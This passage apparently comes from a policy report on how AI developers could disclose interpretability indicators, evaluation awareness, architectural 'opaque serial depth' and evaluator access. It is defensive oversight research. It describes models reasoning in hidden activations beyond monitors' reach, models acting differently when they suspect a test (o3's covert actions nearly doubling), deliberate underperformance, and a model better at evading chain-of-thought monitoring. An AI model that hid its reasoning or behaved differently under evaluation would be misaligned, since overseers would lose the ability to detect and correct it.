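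McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to tests of cybersecurity skills would be fairly easy. Covering internal indicators would require bigger changes because, unlike a benchmark, a probe for evaluation awareness has no answer key. A template for probes therefore has to cover where the labels came from and how often the probe is wrong.

### A record for a probe result

The record below is an illustration, not an existing standard. McCaslin and colleagues pair each criterion with an example answer, so the middle column gives invented answers for laboratory A, whose probe flagged 5.75% of 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example. The right-hand column applies the same fields to a real figure, Anthropic's estimate that features for evaluation awareness were active for genuine reasons on about 0.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's training transcripts. Those features came from an SAE rather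 than a probe, but the same questions apply.

| Field | Invented full entry | Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 575 of 10,000 transcripts flagged (5.75%) | About 0.1% of transcripts |
| Model version | The released version | Versions still in training |
| Layer | Layer 40 of 64, chosen on separate data | Approximate layer |
| Training data of the probe | 4,000 labelled transcripts from two sources, with examples | How researchers found the features |
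| Threshold | Score above 0.9, fixed before the test | Blank |
| Detection rate | 80% (95% interval 71–87%), from 100 known cases | Blank |
| False-alarm rate | 5% (95% interval 4.6–5.4%), from 13,000 transcripts known to lack the property | Blank, but researchers judged which cases were genuine |
| Test set | Simulated audits, with a list of scenario types and one full example | Some of the model's reinforcement learning transcripts |
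| Judge | Two people labelled the known cases and agreed on 94% of them | Anthropic's researchers, with no agreement rate |
| Changes since the last report | New layer, with the old method also run on this model (5.2% flagged) | New SAE, with no comparison of old and new |
| Result on a public reference model | The same procedure on a named open-weight model (3.1% flagged) | Blank |

With the invented entries, a reader could correct A's published 5.75% to about 1%. Sampling error in the error rates and in the test itself would leave a range of roughly 0.2% to 1.8%. Even this wide range would stop anyone from reporting that A's model suspects a test in one in 17 transcripts.

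The most important blank for Anthropic's figure is the detection rate. False alarms are less of a problem because researchers judged which cases were genuine, but nobody knows how many cases the features missed. The true rate would be 0.2% if the features caught half of the genuine cases, and 1% if they caught a tenth.

Anthropic could probably state the threshold in a sentence. The detection rate is much harder to report because evaluation awareness has no ground truth. A template should therefore let developers write "unknown" and explain why, since readers learn more from that than from a blank. STREAM similarly requires developers without a human baseline to explain the omission and offer another way to interpret the score.

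Anthropic came closer to a full record with Claude Mythos Preview, because the 0.3% rate it reported for real coding sessions can serve as a rough false-alarm rate. If the turns were independent, the 95% interval around that rate would be 0.1% to 0.5%. Shire and Kim published both error rates for their probes on open-weight models, but those probes detected harmful prompts, which are much easier to label.

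The public reference model would help readers compare companies. Each company would repeat its whole procedure, including training the probe, on the same open-weight model. If company A flagged 6% of transcripts from that model and company B flagged 2%, a similar gap between their own models would probably come mostly from their methods. Outsiders could also repeat the procedure and catch mistakes in it. But a good result on the reference model wouldn't prove that the method works equally well on a company's closed model.

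### What a checklist changed in medicine

Medical journals have used the CONSORT checklist for decades. First published in 1996, it lists what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get which treatment. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that more than 600 journals endorse it. Endorsement can range from a line of support in the instructions to authors to a requirement that authors follow the checklist.

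The CONSORT checklist seems to have improved reporting somewhat. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2006 review that linked the use of CONSORT to better reporting, although some of the studies it relied on were weak. A later review, summarised by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), looked for effects on 27 outcomes, including all 22 items of the 2001 checklist. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?* describes the gains from endorsement as modest and reporting as still incomplete. CONSORT may not account for all of these gains, since journals chose whether to endorse it, and those that did may already have been more careful.

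Reporting also improved over time. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* examined 284 trials published in prominent journals between 1995 and 2010. Later reports were more likely to explain properly how researchers had hidden upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients, and to include a diagram of what happened to the patients. General medical journals did better than specialist ones. But the 2025 editorial *Inadequate Reporting in Randomized Trials* said that many trial reports still omit basic facts, such as how researchers generated the random assignment or why patients dropped out.

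CONSORT did not stop researchers from changing which results they reported. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) identified 58 misreported trials, whose published outcomes differed from those specified in advance, in five leading journals that all endorsed CONSORT. A team might plan to measure deaths, for example, and then report mainly a blood test that happened to improve. Such a report can look complete to anyone who has not seen the original plan.

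Better reporting also does not fix a trial's flawed methods. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials from 1966 to 2018, found that quality had improved but urgently needed to improve further. It cites evidence that more than 40% of trials had a high risk of bias that researchers could easily have avoided.

AI developers have even more room to choose what they report, because they can compute dozens of internal indicators and publish only a few. Goldacre and colleagues could detect the changed outcomes because researchers had specified their outcomes in advance. A developer could do the same by filing a list of its planned indicators with an outside body before testing, then explaining any it leaves out of its report. Preregistration is rare in AI. Ghosh and colleagues provided a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for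 all 635 benchmarks, though the field is new and few people may have known about it.

### Would developers train toward the metric?

Customers, journalists and regulators would compare the results if every company published the same measure, and each company would want a better result. A measure that becomes a target often stops being a good measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Staufer and colleagues warn that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game their audits. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

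A company could game an internal indicator most crudely by rewarding a model for low probe scores, but it can also distort the figure without training on it. Suppose it has ten candidate versions of a model, each with a true evaluation awareness rate of 5% of transcripts, and measurement error typically moves each reading up or down by about one percentage point. If the company releases the version with the lowest reading, it will publish about 3.5% on average, although that version is no better than the others.

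Changes to training data are harder to judge. Anthropic, for example, removed material that might have taught its models to spot tests. The published rate would fall if this made the models' behaviour in tests more representative, as the company intended, but it would also fall if the models only became less likely to represent a test in the form that a particular probe detects.

One response is to require developers to disclose this exposure. They would report whether the score affected training rewards, the choice of training data or the choice between model versions, and how many training episodes it affected. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some information of this kind about accidental grading of the chain of thought. But a company may not have accurate information to disclose, as Anthropic did not while its own error went unnoticed. Influence on the choice between versions would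 be even harder to document, since a manager might see the scores but decide for other reasons.

Developers could also keep some measures private, because published test prompts can end up in later models' training data. But the staff who train a company's models may still see measures that the company keeps from the public. It would be safer for an outside body to hold a second set of labelled transcripts, run a fresh probe on the company's model, and publish only whether the result agrees with the company's. This would work much like the outside statements in STREAM. Readers would have to trust the outside body, though, because they could not check the private test themselves.

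Rotating the tests would reveal some gaming and keep part of the series intact. Suppose a developer replaces 100 of its 500 test scenarios with each release. If evaluation awareness falls from 10% to 5% on the 400 old scenarios but is 10% on the new ones, the model may have adapted to the old tests. The new scenarios might also just be easier to recognise as tests, so the developer should run them on its previous model too. If that model shows 10% on both sets, adaptation is the more likely explanation.

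These replies only partly answer the objection, which is strongest when a good score brings a reward, such as permission to release a model, and weaker when the score is one piece of evidence among many. Developers that already compute these indicators could train against them without a template. A template would make a good score more valuable to them, but it could also require them to disclose how they got it.

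### Would the template become a ceiling?

A second worry is that developers would publish only what the template requires. Turner, Moher and colleagues describe CONSORT as a "minimum set of recommendations", but an author with a deadline may report only the minimum. Templates also take time to fill in, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards add work for auditors who are already short of time. An interpretability team that spent the last week before a release completing a form might have no time to investigate a strange transcript.

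Reports would lose valuable information if a template left no room for case studies. Some of the most informative passages in Anthropic's system cards are case studies that no standard field would have covered. One investigated why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer, and it showed the weakness of counting deception features.

The methods are also changing too quickly for a fixed template. If developers had agreed in 2025 to report a standard set of SAE features, they might have kept publishing reassuring figures from a method that missed the grader awareness in Mythos 5.

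A template can reduce this risk by standardising how developers describe a measurement instead of the measurement itself. The fields in the illustrative record would still apply if a developer replaced its probe with a better method, although the old and new results would not be directly comparable. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it as testing improves.

A total score out of 28 gives companies a reason to improve, but also a reason to stop once they have collected the points. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks and treat a partly completed card as useful. That makes it easier for a developer to add unusual evidence, but puts less pressure on a company that leaves most of the card blank.

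Most developers still report far less than any ceiling a template might impose. In the comparison by Reed and colleagues, even the best-documented test met just over half of the applicable criteria. A required minimum would probably add more information than it discouraged, as long as developers could also report findings that don't fit the form.

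## Could every developer report one measurement of architecture?

To publish a useful probe result, a developer needs labelled examples and error rates, which it may have no way to get for a property like evaluation awareness. Opaque serial depth measures how long a model could reason without writing anything down. A developer can calculate it from the model's design, without labels or test transcripts, and ordinary training on probe scores or reasoning text cannot lower it. Researchers have already published a definition, an approximate formula and open-source code. No other proposal for a measurement that every company could report is specified as fully.

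### Why a transformer has to write out long reasoning

Information in a transformer can move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but it can return to lower layers only through a written token. A hidden chain of computation in a 60-layer model can therefore pass through at most 60 layers, however long the text is.

Suppose a model has to scramble a number 200 times, each time starting from the previous result, and each scramble takes two layers. With 60 layers it can do 30 scrambles in one pass, so it has to write down at least six intermediate results. Adding 1,000 numbers takes fewer steps in sequence because most of the additions don't depend on each other. The model can add many pairs of numbers at once, then add those sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds.

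Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this difference to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems, including a standard form of planning, have no shortcut like the one for addition.

Redwood Research expects that many of the most dangerous things a model could secretly plan, such as running a copy of itself inside the company without permission, would also need many dependent steps. It admits that some harmful acts need little reasoning, which even a shallow model could do without writing anything revealing.

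### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a poor measure of depth, because layers differ in how much they do and it is often unclear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network into a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and define depth as the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Summing four numbers takes two rounds of pairwise addition, so it increases the depth by 2. Summing *n* numbers increases it by log₂ *n*, rounded up.

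A tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights at once (1 step), adds the products (2) and applies the function (1), which takes 4. The output unit multiplies (1) and adds (2), which takes 3. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

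Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth of a network = the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function

"Reasonable size" means that the circuit's size can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without this limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input could make a deep network count as shallow.

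Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers build one that works and count its depth, which gives an upper bound on the minimum. They then mark points in the computation as readable and measure the longest path between them. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass, measured at the longest text the model can handle.

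Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, by hand and with a program they released.

| Gemma 3 model | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4 billion | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12 billion | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27 billion | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The program's bounds are about 28% too high because it misses shortcuts, such as folding one more addition into a long sum, but it takes seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours and is easier to get wrong. The overestimate is nearly the same for all four models, so it hardly affects comparisons between them. But a developer that used the program for its old model and a hand calculation for its new one would appear to have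 cut the depth by more than a fifth, even if the architecture were the same.

The same definition covers other designs. In a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next, the longest path grows with the length of the text. If a model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer instead of writing a token, each such step lengthens the path by the depth of a full pass. If it can also store activations in a memory that lasts between conversations, and later read, process and rewrite them, neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the path.

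### Which steps count as readable?

The result depends heavily on which points the developer marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that there is no precise technical definition of a readable point. They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what it writes at that point, or looking at what training taught the model to write there.

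Sheffield and colleagues' version, which Redwood Research published in September 2026, relies on the training history. A point counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- In its initial training, the model learned to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Every token the model can produce there got its meaning from that training, apart from simple markers such as the one that ends a text.
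- The developer has not changed the model so that it uses the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

These conditions exclude a model that reasons in new tokens with no connection to human language, even though its tokens are as short and discrete as words. They also close a loophole in which a developer uses a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's final activations into a long text, turns that text back into activations, and starts the next pass from there. The text might look readable, but if it preserved the activations almost perfectly, the model would in effect be reasoning in hidden numbers.

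The conditions are otherwise permissive. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning garbles it, because nobody can predict before training how legible the reasoning will be.

The new version also counts steps differently, treating any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, so a multiplication and the operation after it can sometimes count as one. Under these rules, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same model. A depth figure therefore means little unless the developer also states the counting rules.

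### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers each activation contains, the context length is how many tokens the model can take in, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums in each layer, some over the hidden size and one over the tokens. The 17 covers shorter operations and assumptions about typical proportions, such as that the feed-forward network (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) is four times as wide as the hidden size.

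A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context length of 131,072. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total of 5,160. The table compares this model with some variants.

| Model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Twice the context length | 60 × 87 | 5,220 |
| Twice the hidden size | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
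| Same 60 layers, run twice for each token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 120 layers, run once | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 steps of hidden reasoning instead of written tokens | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

The formula is fairly accurate where someone has checked it by hand. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a context length of 32,768, the formula gives 1,976 and the detailed calculation gives 1,954.

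Making a model wider or letting it read longer texts barely changes its depth, while running the layers twice doubles it. This makes depth a useful measurement, because extra passes through the layers give a model more room for hidden reasoning.

Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The looped model in the example, at 10,320, is below both figures but would stand out against the trend. Redwood Research estimates from the growth of open models and of training compute that the depth of standard transformers rises by a factor of about 1.22 a year, or doubles every three to four years. A developer that ran its model's layers twice would double the depth in one release. Readers would therefore learn more from the depths a developer reports over time than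 from a fixed limit.

### When depth misleads

The measure can overstate a model's capacity for hidden planning. Redwood Research says the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, reveals a flaw in Redwood's definition of depth. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model runs a small rescaling calculation that repeats until the numbers settle. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned, so it cannot contain a hidden plan. Removing these steps shortens the longest path by only 25%, because other long paths run alongside them.

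A company with a closed model in this position could explain the high figure by disclosing only how little computation the extra steps do and how few learned parameters they use. Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is a less clear case. It passes information between tokens in a way that adds real depth, which Redwood Research considers somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. Developers would need outsiders to help judge cases like this, because each would otherwise be tempted to exclude the steps that raise its own figure.

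A model may also leave much of its capacity for hidden reasoning unused. DiffusionGemma counts as deep under these rules because it carries hidden numbers from one draft of its text to the next. Yet it did about as well as an ordinary Gemma model on the public part of OpenAI's monitorability suite. A reader who saw only its depth would expect a much bigger difference, though it might use more of this capacity after heavier training.

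A dangerous change can also leave the figure almost the same. Suppose a company has a thousand deep models that write to each other in English, then lets them exchange activations instead. The depth might not rise much, but the models could now coordinate without writing anything a monitor could read. Redwood Research suggests separately measuring the largest amount of computation that hidden signals connect without a readable step in between.

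### What companies would publish

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish the rough distribution of depth across all their near-frontier models, meaning every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include research prototypes that they never plan to release. A company can abandon a design more easily at the prototype stage, and other scientists would hear about new architectures before they reached the public.

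A hypothetical example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose a company has eight near-frontier models. Seven are between 2.5 and 3.1 times as deep as the smallest Gemma 3 model, and the eighth, a prototype, is 400 times as deep. The company's system cards would cover only models from the shallow group, so readers would not know that it was scaling up a model that reasons mostly in internal activations rather than text.

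Redwood Research prefers multiples to absolute figures. A developer would calculate the depth of its own model and of an open-weight model using the same method and shortcuts, then publish the ratio. The invented 60-layer model would be 2.6 times as deep as the smallest Gemma 3 model (5,160 / 1,954). If it ran its layers twice, the ratio would be 5.3, and competitors could not tell from that ratio whether it ran 60 layers twice or 120 layers once.

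The ratio also removes much of the effect of different counting rules, but only if the company applies the same rules to both models. If it used Redwood Research's rules for its own model and divided by the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for Gemma, the ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.1.

An independent party would verify the figures. Redwood Research thinks the verifier would not need to see the architecture, because it could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. This would probably work well against large deceptions, since an engineer would know whether the company's models reason in hidden loops, and several people would have to keep quiet about a false denial. It would work less well for small differences, since few employees would know whether the right ratio was 2.6 or 3.1. A stricter verifier could watch the company run the open-source program on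 its model's code, but that might reveal the design that the interviews are meant to keep secret.

Companies would also publish a policy document, which would explain:

- which architectures they think could make monitoring much harder, and how they would recognise one
- what evidence would convince them that a suspect architecture is safe to monitor after all
- how they weigh performance against monitorability when they design models

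Redwood Research also wants to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers a company devotes to suspect architectures. Companies would report depth along with evidence about monitorability, including stress tests in which researchers prompt or train a model to hide its reasoning. Outside experts would review this evidence about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method made a near-frontier model much deeper. Companies would also describe in general terms whether their agents exchange activations or share a memory made of them.

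Disclosure would also have to cover the common practice of training new models on the outputs of older ones. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might pick up skills it could not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies disclose when they train a model on a deep model's outputs.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

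Redwood Research suggests that companies could measure what their models can do without writing out any reasoning, either in addition to measuring depth or as an alternative. A company would score each model with and without a chain of thought, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compare the two scores with the historical trend.

Suppose that in earlier models a 10-point rise in the overall score usually came with a 5-point rise in the score without reasoning. If a new architecture raised the overall score by 4 points and the score without reasoning by 8, it would have improved hidden reasoning four times as much as the trend predicts. Readers could conclude this without knowing anything about the architecture.

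A model's ability when it has to answer immediately is closer to what people want to know than its depth is, but it is harder to measure. The model may not try its hardest, or may deliberately underperform. Researchers can train it on similar tasks to bring out its full ability, but with enough training they may teach it something new. Redwood Research points out that nobody has a standard method for this. A company also cannot know the score before it trains the model, so it could not use the score to decide whether to build it.

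Readers could check the two measures against each other. If depth doubled and the score without reasoning followed its usual trend, the model would probably be making little use of its extra depth. If depth stayed the same and the score rose sharply, readers would know to look for another cause.

### The dispute over Astra's depth

A measurement of architecture matters a great deal when a company keeps its architecture secret, as with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release the model, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a looped design. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who wrote that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

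A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer model. Looping is attractive because it saves computing power. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation.

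Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to this report that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If the total depth is modest, whether a company reached it by looping layers or by stacking them should matter little for monitoring. Both versions of the invented model above have a depth of 10,320 and are equally worrying under Redwood Research's definition.

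The argument is sound as far as it goes, but outsiders could not check the claim it depends on, that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and outsiders did not know how Pachocki had counted depth. If he was counting circuit depth, the figure would depend on the counting rules and on how hard someone had looked for shortcuts.

Even if the claim is accurate, it allows for a large jump. If GPT-4's depth is set at 100, anything between 50 and 200 is within a factor of two. OpenAI's previous model could have a depth of 65 and Astra 195, and both would be within that range even though depth had tripled in one release. Redwood Research considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. This is an outsider's guess, and Redwood's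 chief scientist had already strongly criticised OpenAI. The ratio of Astra's depth to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would show whether the guess is right.

The statement also covered only present models. A looped model can sometimes run more loops than its developer normally uses, so its depth in today's product may be well below its maximum. Redwood Research prefers the maximum depth in actual use, but it thinks the greatest depth at which a model still works well is also informative. For a looped model, the second figure may matter more, because the developer could increase the loops later without building a new model.

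Many critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Several told Kahn they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Redwood Research published its proposal a week later.

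### Did the architecture make Astra harder to monitor?

Astra scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's monitorability tests, and Redwood Research and Pachocki disagree about how much Astra's architecture contributed. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

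OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, partly supports both. It examines controllability and what a model can do without a chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models do better without a chain of thought if pretraining leaves them with lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately, or if they have "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

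Greater capability could have this effect without any change in depth. Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can do in one pass, but a weak model may use few of those steps well. A stronger model with the same number of layers can do more useful reasoning in each pass, so it needs to write less of it down. If this is the main cause of Astra's decline, reporting depth would have given no warning.

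That is a good reason not to rely on depth alone, but the figure would still be useful. If OpenAI published the depths of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and they were nearly equal, OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing. If Astra were three times as deep, readers would have to take architecture seriously as a possible cause, though they still could not separate its effect from those of the other changes OpenAI made at the same time.

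Cost may also push companies toward less readable reasoning. Inc. Russia's summary of the November study mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. The summary also gives a reason for caution about the stand-ins, because in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for Astra's successor, reports that OpenAI found the new model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

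Pachocki also signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that its signatories asked developers to report on this kind of change. After the reports about Astra, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would share more about its architecture.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which summarises the article in The Information. If those companies adopt them, a depth figure from OpenAI alone would not show whether Astra is unusually deep or whether the whole industry is building deeper models.

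## What access would outside researchers need?

The access outside researchers need depends on the indicator, and for some indicators it is much narrower than full access to the model. An outsider could check OpenAI's claim about Astra's depth without running the model, because depth follows from the design. Measuring how often Astra identifies its situation as a possible test would require reading its hidden reasoning or its activations.

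Evaluators usually distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access covers only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access includes activations, gradients and weights. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one number in its input or activations changed slightly.

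### The least access for each indicator

| What the outsider wants to measure | Least access to the model | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model mentions tests or graders | Raw chain of thought | Test prompts, and a person or model to do the counting |
| CoT monitorability and controllability | Raw chain of thought | A test suite and, for monitorability, a monitor model |
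| Whether reasoning about tests changes behaviour | Raw chain of thought that the outsider can edit before the model continues | Scenarios in which the model could misbehave |
| Probe scores | Activations at chosen layers | Labelled transcripts |
| SAE features | Activations at one layer | The developer's SAE, or enough activations to train a new one |
| Verbalizer descriptions | Activations at one layer | The developer's verbalizer, or fine-tuning access and a lot of computing power |
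| Effect of steering | A steerable endpoint, which runs the model while adding or suppressing a direction | The developer's directions, or activations from which to build new ones |
| Which inputs or features led to an answer | Gradients | Examples of the behaviour |
| What the model can do without writing out its reasoning | Fine-tuning, to bring out its full ability | Separate tasks for training and testing |
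| The developer's own published probe result | Activations at the same layer | The developer's probe, threshold, test set and model version |
| Opaque serial depth | None | The architecture, or a verifier whom both sides trust |
| Whether graders saw the reasoning | None | Training logs |

Outside researchers who use the developer's probe and test set can catch mistakes in the published figure, but they inherit any flaws in the probe's labels. If they use their own probe and transcripts, they can test the conclusion independently, but may not know why their result differs. It would be better to run each probe on both sets of transcripts. Suppose the developer's probe flags 5% of the developer's transcripts, and the outsiders' probe flags 9% of their own. If the developer's probe also flags 9% of the outsiders' transcripts, the gap probably comes from the transcripts, but if it flags 5%, the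 gap probably comes from the probes.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators need information from the company and enough time to work, as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues combine these three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one below. They do this partly to specify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for it without defining it.

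| Dimension | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs and outputs, raw chain of thought, snapshots from training, versions without safety training, and the ability to turn off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, and the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward an objective the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
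| Information | The system prompt, the model's tools, sensitive topics in its training data, and the company's statements about its own tests | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods, and the settings used to run the model | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

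These levels don't suit internal indicators well, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities. They class limited access to activations as grey-box, but include activations only in Access Level 3. An evaluator at Access Level 2 could therefore retrain the model to bring out a hidden skill, but could not run a probe. For someone checking a claim about evaluation awareness, one layer of activations would be far more useful than fine-tuning.

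Experts also disagree about which access level should include the raw chain of thought. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the same three levels but puts it in the second. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and Google supported the project. A company could therefore offer "Level 1 access" with or without the raw chain of thought, which evaluators need to count a model's remarks about tests.

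The information dimension of access covers how much an evaluator can learn about the company's own figures. At the lowest level, the company might only confirm that its internal results do not conflict with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the next level, the evaluator learns how the company ran its tests and can judge whether the methods were sound. The evaluator sees the full reports and transcripts only at the top level, and these could reveal that the company tried several probes and published the results of the most flattering one.

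Time is often the tightest constraint. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. Training a probe, measuring its error rates and trying it on a second kind of transcript would be hard to do in a week. During a longer evaluation, though, the company may keep changing the model, and the released version may differ from the one the evaluators studied.

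Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Access Level 2 today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so they argue for the top level using studies of open models.

### The argument for equal access

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the most direct case for deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing institute AVERI. The paper starts with tests for loss of control, which look for behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge. These tests are informative only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

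This speculation appears to affect behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions nearly doubled, from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Disruption to the model's reasoning is a poor explanation for both the rise and the fall, so the content of the passages probably mattered.

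Apollo Research's next premise is that evaluators who read a model's reasoning text would still miss much of its evaluation awareness. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unverbalized evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalized awareness. It also expects more capable models to get better at hiding their awareness, and claims that signs of it are harder to train away in the activations than in the output.

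Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, the relevant tools, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. More broadly, they should get access equivalent to whatever the company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company shows that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. For example, if a company steers its model to reduce its awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

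The o3 experiment is good evidence for part of this list, since it required editable reasoning text but not activations. The case for activations depends on probes and verbalizers, whose error rates for evaluation awareness nobody knows. That uncertainty is arguably a reason to let outsiders try the tools, since they could check whether another team's probe gives a similar rate. The uncertainty does not justify Apollo Research's stronger position that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness always affects black-box results. When Anthropic suppressed awareness in its own models, their behaviour often changed only modestly. Apollo Research also does this kind of testing professionally, so it would benefit from wider access.

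An advantage of the parity rule is that nobody has to decide in advance how much access is enough. If a company's own staff needed steering to reach a conclusion, an outsider checking that conclusion probably needs it too. But under parity alone, a company that does little internal research would have to give outsiders little access, so the minimum list matters. Outsiders would also need to know which tools the internal team used, and a company can leave these out of its system card.

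### What could leak

Companies have good reason to worry that outsiders with activations could steal a model, because someone who sees enough of its internal numbers can sometimes work out the weights. Much of a neural network consists of multiplying numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. Suppose a tiny step takes two numbers, multiplies them by unknown weights *a* and *b*, and adds them. An evaluator sees that inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and that inputs of 3 and 1 give 9:

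a + 2b = 8

3a + b = 9

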